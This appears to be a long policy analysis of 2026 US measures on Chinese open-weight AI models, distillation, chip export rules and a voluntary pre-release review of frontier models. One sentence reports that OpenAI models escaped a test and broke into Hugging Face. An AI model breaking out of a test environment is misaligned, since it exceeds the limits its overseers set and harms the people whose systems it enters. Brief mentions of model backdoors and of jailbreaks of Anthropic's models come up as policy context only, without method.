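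The plan makes recommendations and does not bind developers. An agency would still have needed a statute to restrict a release, and the plan gave agencies a political reason not to look for one.

### Exports and tests of Chinese models

The advisers were warier of Chinese models. They wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to check whether these models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. CAISI would also look for foreign influence and security flaws, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), in adversaries' systems that Americans already use. The plan also calls for testing whether the best American models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. The advisers reasoned that these models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. A year earlier, NTIA had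 suggested using closed models in much the same way.

If CAISI tested a Chinese model and found a backdoor, it could publish the finding, but the plan doesn't authorize it to order a company to stop using the model.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on AI exports. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) sets a policy of spreading American AI to reduce other countries' dependence on "AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set up a programme inviting groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for a named country or region. The winning packages get priority for federal support such as loans, guarantees and political risk insurance.

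The order does not mention open weights. A package could include either an open or a closed model, and the order gives no preference to either. A subsidised package has to compete with the free weights that Chinese developers were already offering foreign customers. The order also does nothing about American companies that choose Chinese models for their own products, and those companies became the main worry in Washington over the following year.

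### Four measures dropped in 2025

Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026) reports that officials considered at least four measures against Chinese models during 2025. One person close to the administration described three of them, and another described the fourth. No draft text is public, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios's questions. The outlines below therefore depend on the accounts of two unnamed people, and the analysis of how each measure would have worked is based on how similar measures usually work.

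The first was an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accept liability for a breach. The obvious targets were hosting providers, which earn a modest margin on models they get for free. No test can prove that a model's billions of weights contain no hidden trigger. Faced with unlimited liability for a customer's breach, most providers would probably have dropped the Chinese models, so the order could have been an effective ban.

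It isn't clear what law would have supported the order, and Axios mentions no statute. The effect on weights already downloaded would have depended on what "host" meant. If it meant selling access to others, a bank running DeepSeek on its own servers would have had no new duty. Some customers would then have moved from hosting providers to private machines, where nobody watches for abuse. If "host" included running a model for oneself, the order would have covered far more companies, and officials would have had no easy way to find them.

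Commerce also considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company. *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that a listing requires a licence for exports, re-exports and domestic transfers that involve the company, if the goods, software or technology fall under US export rules. Axios reports that listing the developers would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but an American who downloads a file that a listed company has published is not sending the company anything.

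For example, Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, is on the Entity List, yet its weights remain public, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China observe in a joint report. A listing does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, but it can still hurt a developer by making American chips and software harder to get. It can also deter customers, because a company may need a licence to send a listed developer technical data or a customised version of its model, and cautious lawyers may advise against dealing with the developer at all.

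The third measure came closest to covering the use of a model. In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Axios does not name the legal basis, but the most likely one is Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019. That order lets the commerce secretary block or set conditions on transactions that pose an undue or unacceptable risk and involve information technology designed, developed or supplied by a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. "Transaction" includes acquiring, installing and using the technology. Such a rule could have bound American businesses directly, including those that already had a copy of a model on their servers.

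The department used this power in 2024 against Kaspersky, the Russian maker of antivirus software. It banned new sales and, a few months later, updates, but let existing customers keep the software at their own risk. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban hardly needed to cover existing copies. Weights don't need updates, so a similar rule would have left every downloaded model as useful as before. Banning use would have gone further, but Commerce would have had to find the users and decide whether a model that an American company had retrained from Chinese weights still counted as Chinese. The 2019 order rests on IEEPA, the emergency statute for foreign transactions, and the courts would have to decide whether that statute covers published weights at all.

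The last of the four measures was an advisory that the National Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered issuing about the threat from Chinese AI developers. An advisory is not binding, so its effect depends on how security officers, insurers and company boards respond to it. It can influence people who already have the weights, since they can choose to delete them or keep the model away from sensitive systems. It is odd that officials dropped the advisory along with the heavier measures, because one takes little effort to issue and is easy to correct.

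Axios reports that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. It names Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, among the key voices, and says national security officials gained influence after he and others left.

After the 2025 measures failed over regulation, the Entity List came up again before the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

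### Kimi K3 and the retreat

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet built, according to *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026). It cost less to use than its American competitors, and demand was so high that Moonshot paused new subscriptions. Independent rankings put the model between first and third, depending on the test, though Moonshot wrote that it still trailed the most powerful closed models.

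Trump's current and former advisers disagreed in public about what it meant. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed American companies for weakening their own models with too many safeguards. Krishnan endorsed an investor's argument for leaving the matter to the market. Within a week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese firms that copied American models covertly and on an industrial scale, writing that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table." He did not announce a decision, but his was a public statement by a named official, unlike most of the record on Chinese models.

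The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account based on more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures. According to that account, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks privately debating whether to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The three also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

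A cloud ban would have been harsher than the 2025 draft on liability, at least for the developers. Moonshot rents computing and sells access to its own models, and the ban would have stopped American cloud companies from helping with either. But an American provider that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it for American customers does not necessarily do business with Moonshot. Such a provider might have been able to keep offering the model unless officials wrote the ban to cover the model as well as the company.

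The AI industry was split over restrictions. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly keep their models closed, pressed for them on national security grounds. OpenAI told the paper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic declined to comment. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against restrictions in messages and calls to officials, saying that open models speed up innovation and help defend networks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X. An alliance Nvidia launched for open security tools grew from a handful of members to more than 230.

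Both camps had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and would have gained from losing cheap competitors. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Google rent out computers for the same purpose. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" in which security was mostly a secondary argument. He may be right about the companies' motives, but their claims about risks and benefits could still be correct.

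The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. On July 24, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) had said that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By mid-October the administration had listed none over copying, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Industry officials had expected no hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which was due in September.

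An order to promote open models was also possible that summer. Semafor reported in July that a senior White House official, again unnamed, had not ruled out further executive action on open models and China, beyond the order on AI and cybersecurity Trump signed in June. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had proposed its own framework to the administration.

### The distillation dispute

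The administration's main public complaint about Chinese developers concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a developer that wants a better programming model can send a stronger model hundreds of thousands of programming problems, collect the solutions and any reasoning the model shows, and train its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it.

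In a memo of April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials called the charge groundless, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). That week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign actors that extract key technical features from closed American models and punish them with measures including sanctions.

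After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned what he described as large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing American technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* described this distinction as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. The distinction allows this because the accusation concerns how a company got its training data, whether or not it releases its weights. But sanctions against Moonshot would not stop existing copies of Kimi K3 from working on other people's computers.

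The most detailed official evidence is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies assess that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide their customers' identities, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

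The advisory gives findings without the underlying evidence, and some details are questionable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after July 2025. DeepSeek later updated its models, so the agencies may have meant those versions. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to run, so nobody needs a false account to get its outputs.

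Others doubt that distillation explains the Chinese models' quality. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that it could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, even though his employer is one of the supposed victims. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that its effect is overstated and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but developers usually add such data late in training, when a small amount of good data can greatly change a model. Distillation could well have saved Moonshot months of work without being the main reason its model is good.

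Unlike the advisory that officials shelved in 2025, the agencies' advisory addresses its three main recommendations to American AI developers, not to businesses that run Chinese weights. It recommends that developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer pays for worse answers without knowing it. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, compared picking out unauthorised distillation from ordinary use to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". In October, Anthropic introduced technical defences that include stopping users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning.

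### Dependence or ordinary competition

The fullest case for worry is the joint report that the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American carriers bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairmen think a model would be harder to remove than this equipment, since people can copy it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

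They say China's government wants this to happen. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses while charging prices American companies struggle to match. The chairmen also see the terms changing, as some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

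American companies have adopted these models widely. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built a model for its programming tool Cursor on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash, the delivery company, sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Chinese models were the three most used in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than large companies do, so the ranking is a poor guide to usage across the economy.

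The comparison with Huawei is weaker in some ways than the chairmen suggest. A carrier paid Huawei for equipment and depended on it for repairs. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, according to the summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Nobody can recall published weights, so Beijing can't switch off a copy running in Virginia, and a stricter licence on the next version does not delete the last one. Dependence would come mainly from wanting that next version. If Alibaba stops publishing Qwen, a company that has spent a year customising it has to keep an ageing model or redo the work with another one.

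People who see the models' popularity as ordinary competition point out that customers chose them for ordinary reasons. Sacks argued that the leading closed developers wanted the government to get rid of their open competitors, and an unnamed source told Axios that those developers or their allies propose a ban to the administration every three to five months. Uren adds that Chinese open models do work that closed American ones sometimes refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved real attack commands. The company instead ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, which let it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days and keep the stolen credentials and attack data in-house.

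The Hugging Face case shows the value of a capable open model, but an American model of similar quality would have done as well. The two sides agree on this more than on anything else. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines whether US strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees recommended an American open-weight initiative, and the administration adopted a similar aim after its retreat in the summer.

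They differ on whether American open models can succeed while subsidised Chinese ones are free to use. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI all publish models, but the committees found no American alternative that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. If subsidies explain that gap, support for American developers may never be enough without some limit on the Chinese models. If the gap exists because American companies have put their best work into closed models, competition is more likely to push them to release better open ones, and a restriction would remove that pressure. The committees' evidence of Chinese state support favours the first explanation, but they don't show how much of the price gap is due to that support.

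### Disclosure and federal purchasing

The newest proposal is meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without restricting them. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making American companies post a notice on their websites if they use Chinese AI. The Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes a plan to "name and shame" companies without angering industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would go through formal rulemaking. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

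A disclosure duty would apply to any company that runs a model, regardless of where or when it got the weights, so it could cover copies downloaded years ago. Its effect would depend on how it defined use. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs a few Chinese ones through approved US providers. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has substantially retrained. Anysphere's coding tool uses Kimi, which its customers may not know. Exempting those customers would leave most of the use hidden, but if they also had to disclose it, the notice would soon appear on so many thousands of websites that it would embarrass nobody.

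The plan would also need a legal basis, and Reuters mentions none. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, still welcomed the idea as an important step.

The government has more freedom to restrict its own purchases. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent company off its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in China and other adversary countries, with some exceptions. The House committees want to go further and bar Chinese models from work under federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is one of the 12 recommendations described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

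Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. This suggests there was no effective government-wide ban on Chinese models, or that nobody had checked which model the website used.

A purchasing ban can deal with downloaded weights better than most of the other measures, because an agency can order its staff to delete them and make deletion a condition of a contract. The ban is harder to enforce on contractors. An engineer at a defence supplier might use a programming tool whose model was derived from Kimi, and neither the engineer nor the supplier would necessarily know. To address this, the committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product. It would have to trace a model back through several rounds of retraining by different companies, and somebody would have to check its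 accuracy.

### The rule on remote access to chips

The Commerce Department had for years restricted Chinese developers' access to computing power through export rules on advanced chips, but it relaxed those rules somewhat in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review. Exporters had to meet conditions, including that the buyer in China would screen its customers to stop banned companies from using the chips remotely.

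Data centres outside China were a bigger gap. In May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese developer therefore could not get round the controls by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. But it could still train a model by renting time on chips that a Singaporean company had bought legally.

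The November rule covers rented computing power. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule makes chip exporters and data centre operators responsible for knowing who is renting. Biden had also worried about foreign customers of cloud companies, but his order would only have made American providers report them.

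The measures could significantly delay new Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* reports that Z.ai, which had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, may now wait until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* adds that American developers are also cutting off distillation, so the Chinese companies are losing training data as well as computing power. They have some alternatives, such as Z.ai's one-gigawatt data centre, which uses only Chinese chips, though a data centre's power consumption is a poor measure of how much useful computing its chips can do.

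The rule applies to developers of both closed and open models, and it slows the development of future models without affecting those already published. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 need far less computing power to run than to train, and an American company can run either on its own machines without applying for a licence.

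## Trump's June 2026 order and the exclusion of open models

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about six weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The order told agencies to strengthen the country's cyber defences and to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show officials their most capable models before release. It requires nothing of companies and does not mention open weights. Officials then wrote a framework to carry out the order but have not published it. People briefed on it in August said it covers only closed models. The government took its most forceful action against an American model that year on a different legal basis, sending an export control letter that led Anthropic to switch off two closed models in June.

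### Mythos and the idea of licensing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss what the model could do. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the June order to the Mythos announcement.

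For a few weeks the administration seemed ready to regulate. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI". Technology companies and others in the White House objected, and the administration had dropped the idea by the time a draft order leaked in May.

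### The cyber defence tasks

Trump opened the order by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Most of the rest assigns tasks to agencies. The table lists the main ones, taken from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register.

| Task | Who leads it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
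| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Prioritise the defence of military systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
| Issue binding directives on civilian agencies' systems, and widen access to defensive tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | July 2 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Secretary of the Treasury | July 2 |
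| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for advanced models | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | August 1 |
| Prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted computer crime | Attorney General | None |

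The clearinghouse matters most for open-weight models, although Trump did not set it up with them in mind. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join it voluntarily. Its members are supposed to coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and distribute the patches. Once a hospital installs a patch, no attacker can exploit that flaw in its systems, including one who runs a modified open model on a private machine. The marginal risk of an open release depends partly on how fast defenders act, so a clearinghouse that worked well would lower that risk without restricting any models.

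The clearinghouse may not work well. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated, and that the Treasury did not specifically request fiscal 2027 funds for the clearinghouse. It also warns that collecting sensitive data on models and threats in federal systems gives attackers a target. CSIS questions the choice of the Treasury, because much of the government's technical expertise is in agencies that have only a supporting role. However, Bessent had been unusually active on the subject, and banks are an obvious thing to protect first.

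Trump also told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including access to advanced models where appropriate.

### Covered frontier models

Section 3 contains the order's policy on the models themselves. It gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, Trump's science adviser, CISA and others. The agencies must also consult the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, through the national cyber director, about the section 3 work as a whole, but she is not among the people listed for the determination itself. CSIS sees a political role for her in deciding which models count, which is somewhat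 more than the text suggests.

Unlike the compute threshold in Biden's order, a test of what a model can do would catch a small model that hacks well, or an older one improved by fine-tuning. But any developer could work out whether it had passed Biden's threshold, while nobody outside the government knows the NSA's. There are plausible reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on a known test, and the questions might reveal attack methods.

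The threshold also covers less than Biden's definition did, because it concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help an amateur grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", a group the two sides can choose together and that gets the model before the public. For example, a company could give a model to the NSA on March 1, to a group of banks and utilities on March 31, and to everyone else in June. The order does not set the length of time between the partner release and the public release.

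This sequence would suit an open-weight model at least as well as a closed one. A developer can hold back weights for a month as easily as it can delay a paid service. The partners would have more reason to hurry with an open-weight model, because attackers can keep using it indefinitely once it is published. Section 3 refers to "AI models" without qualification, so an open-weight developer could have taken part in the scheme as Trump ordered it.

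It is not clear how much the scheme added. CSIS notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's CAISI examine their models before release. On that view, the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find problems.

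### The bar on licensing and the computer crime section

In section 3(c), Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises the government to make developers get a licence or other approval before they build or release a new AI model. The clause also mentions "publication" and "distribution", words that describe posting weights on a website better than they describe running a chatbot, so it protects open-weight developers too.

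The clause prevents agencies from treating section 3 as a source of power to license models. Tech Policy Press reads it more broadly than its wording, as explicitly forbidding an approval system like the FDA's, but the clause does not stop agencies from using powers they already have under statutes. The usual general provisions in section 5 expressly preserve those powers, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

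In Section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes while doing so. He named the federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. He created no new offence, and could not have done so by executive order. Section 4 is the one part of the order that clearly applies to a person misusing a downloaded open-weight model, because it covers what someone does with a model, regardless of who made it or how they released it. Catching that person is difficult because no developer has an account name or conversation record to give investigators.

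### The May draft and the postponed signing

Trump was supposed to sign the order on May 21, in front of executives from AI and cybersecurity companies, but called it off hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* has the full draft, which matches the signed order almost word for word. BGR, a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences. Trump cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and he added the commerce secretary to the people whom the agencies must consult. Like the signed order, the draft contained the bar on licensing and didn't mention open weights.

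News reports give three explanations for the delay. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Gizmodo, citing Politico, gives two others. One is that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, went to him the night before and argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. The other is that the most prominent chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

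Trump's own explanation fits the change he made, because a shorter review delays a release less. The chief executives' absence could explain why he postponed the signing but not why he changed the text, and he eventually signed the order in private. Sacks's third argument fits the outcome least well, because the final text does no more than the draft to stop a voluntary scheme from becoming mandatory. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps "won the battle" over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

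Trump also faced pressure to sign the order from Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, who had written to him calling for more oversight of dangerous models.

### The August framework

Officials presented the voluntary framework to AI companies at the White House on August 4, three days after the order's deadline. They had already circulated a draft and received the companies' edits. They did not let anyone at the meeting photograph or scan the document, so even the companies that attended have had to rely on memory. The description below comes mainly from people who were briefed and spoke anonymously to reporters.

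According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This definition excludes open models, and the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. During the review, which can last 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

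*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". In a later Axios story, one person said the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The story also reports that the framework has no procedure for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

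The definition also departs from Trump's order, which bases coverage on a model's performance on the NSA's cyber benchmark. The framework reportedly adds a condition about how the developer distributes the model, which has no bearing on how well the model hacks. Officials therefore chose to exclude open models, and they could reverse that choice without a new order.

The exclusion could also be awkward to apply. A model still in training is neither open nor closed, because its developer has not yet released it. Whether it is covered depends on what the developer intends to do, which can change. A company might take a model through the review, sell access to it for six months, and then publish the weights. The reported terms do not address this case. Officials would have assessed the model, but on the assumption that its developer could monitor users and switch it off.

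### Reasons for leaving open models out

The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. The reasons below come from outsiders and anonymous sources, and none is fully convincing by itself.

Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework depends on developers wanting to cooperate with the US government, and the Chinese companies behind the leading open models have little reason to. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Hoefer treats restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and purchasing. His argument explains why officials didn't design the framework around Chinese developers, but not why they left out American ones such as Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, which could have volunteered.

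Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the administration seems more afraid of a few companies controlling closed AI than of competition from Chinese models. That would also explain the exemption for American developers, and it fits the AI Action Plan's support for open models. Lobbying may have played a part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the week before the August meeting, though nobody has reported that he asked for this exemption.

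The order may also have excluded open models because keeping a model in a secure room for a month, with a log of every user, can seem pointless if anyone will soon be able to download it. The precaution makes some sense when the developer will still control access afterwards. But the main purpose of early access in Trump's order is to let defenders find and fix flaws first, and that purpose applies more strongly to open models.

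### The critics' case

Some critics think the exclusion favours open models, and Chinese ones in particular. An American company with a leading closed model faces up to a month of review, while American open-weight developers and Chinese ones such as Moonshot face none. Chan notes that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which he doubted the administration wanted.

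Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights were not sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The second worry depends on customers knowing which models officials have reviewed. A bank can't demand a reviewed model if both the list and the standards are secret. But developers could advertise that they took part, and a cautious buyer might accept that as a mark of quality without asking what the review involved. The first worry is also easy to overstate, because the scheme is voluntary and a month is short compared with the time needed to build a frontier model. Neither group of critics has shown an effect on sales or release dates.

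A third complaint, which seems the strongest, is about security. If the government believes that some models can hack well enough to need a review, an open model with the same abilities needs one at least as much, since its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Officials could answer with NTIA's 2024 argument that testing closed models gives early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, though this helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

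Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework later, according to Mitchell (2026) in the Daily Signal article *SCOOP*. The clause protecting open models "once they've been released" would not prevent this, because a review before release does not restrict a model afterwards. In mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and the government had not published the text.

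People with very different views on regulation have criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI in public. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the document. The administration's defenders cite national security and point out that the framework is still changing.

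### The export restrictions on Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including some of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

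A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government did not publish it or state its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. This law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such "is informed" letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

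Anthropic said the government was worried about reported jailbreaks, or ways around the models' safeguards. The company said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other developers' models. Some observers suspected officials had singled Anthropic out. The Department of War had named it a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Both accounts are hard to judge without the letter.

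The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that over the same period the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

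The letter worked quickly because both models were closed, so Anthropic could turn them off in a day. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 11, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the letter. Anthropic would also have had a strong argument that the weights fell under the "published" exclusion in the export regulations.

### Whether the voluntary scheme works as licensing

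Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner used nearly the same phrase in his title two months later. A licensing system requires companies to get permission before a release, lets officials refuse it, and penalises companies that release without it. Formally, the framework does none of this. Trump's order states that section 3 authorises no such requirement, and companies can decline to take part.

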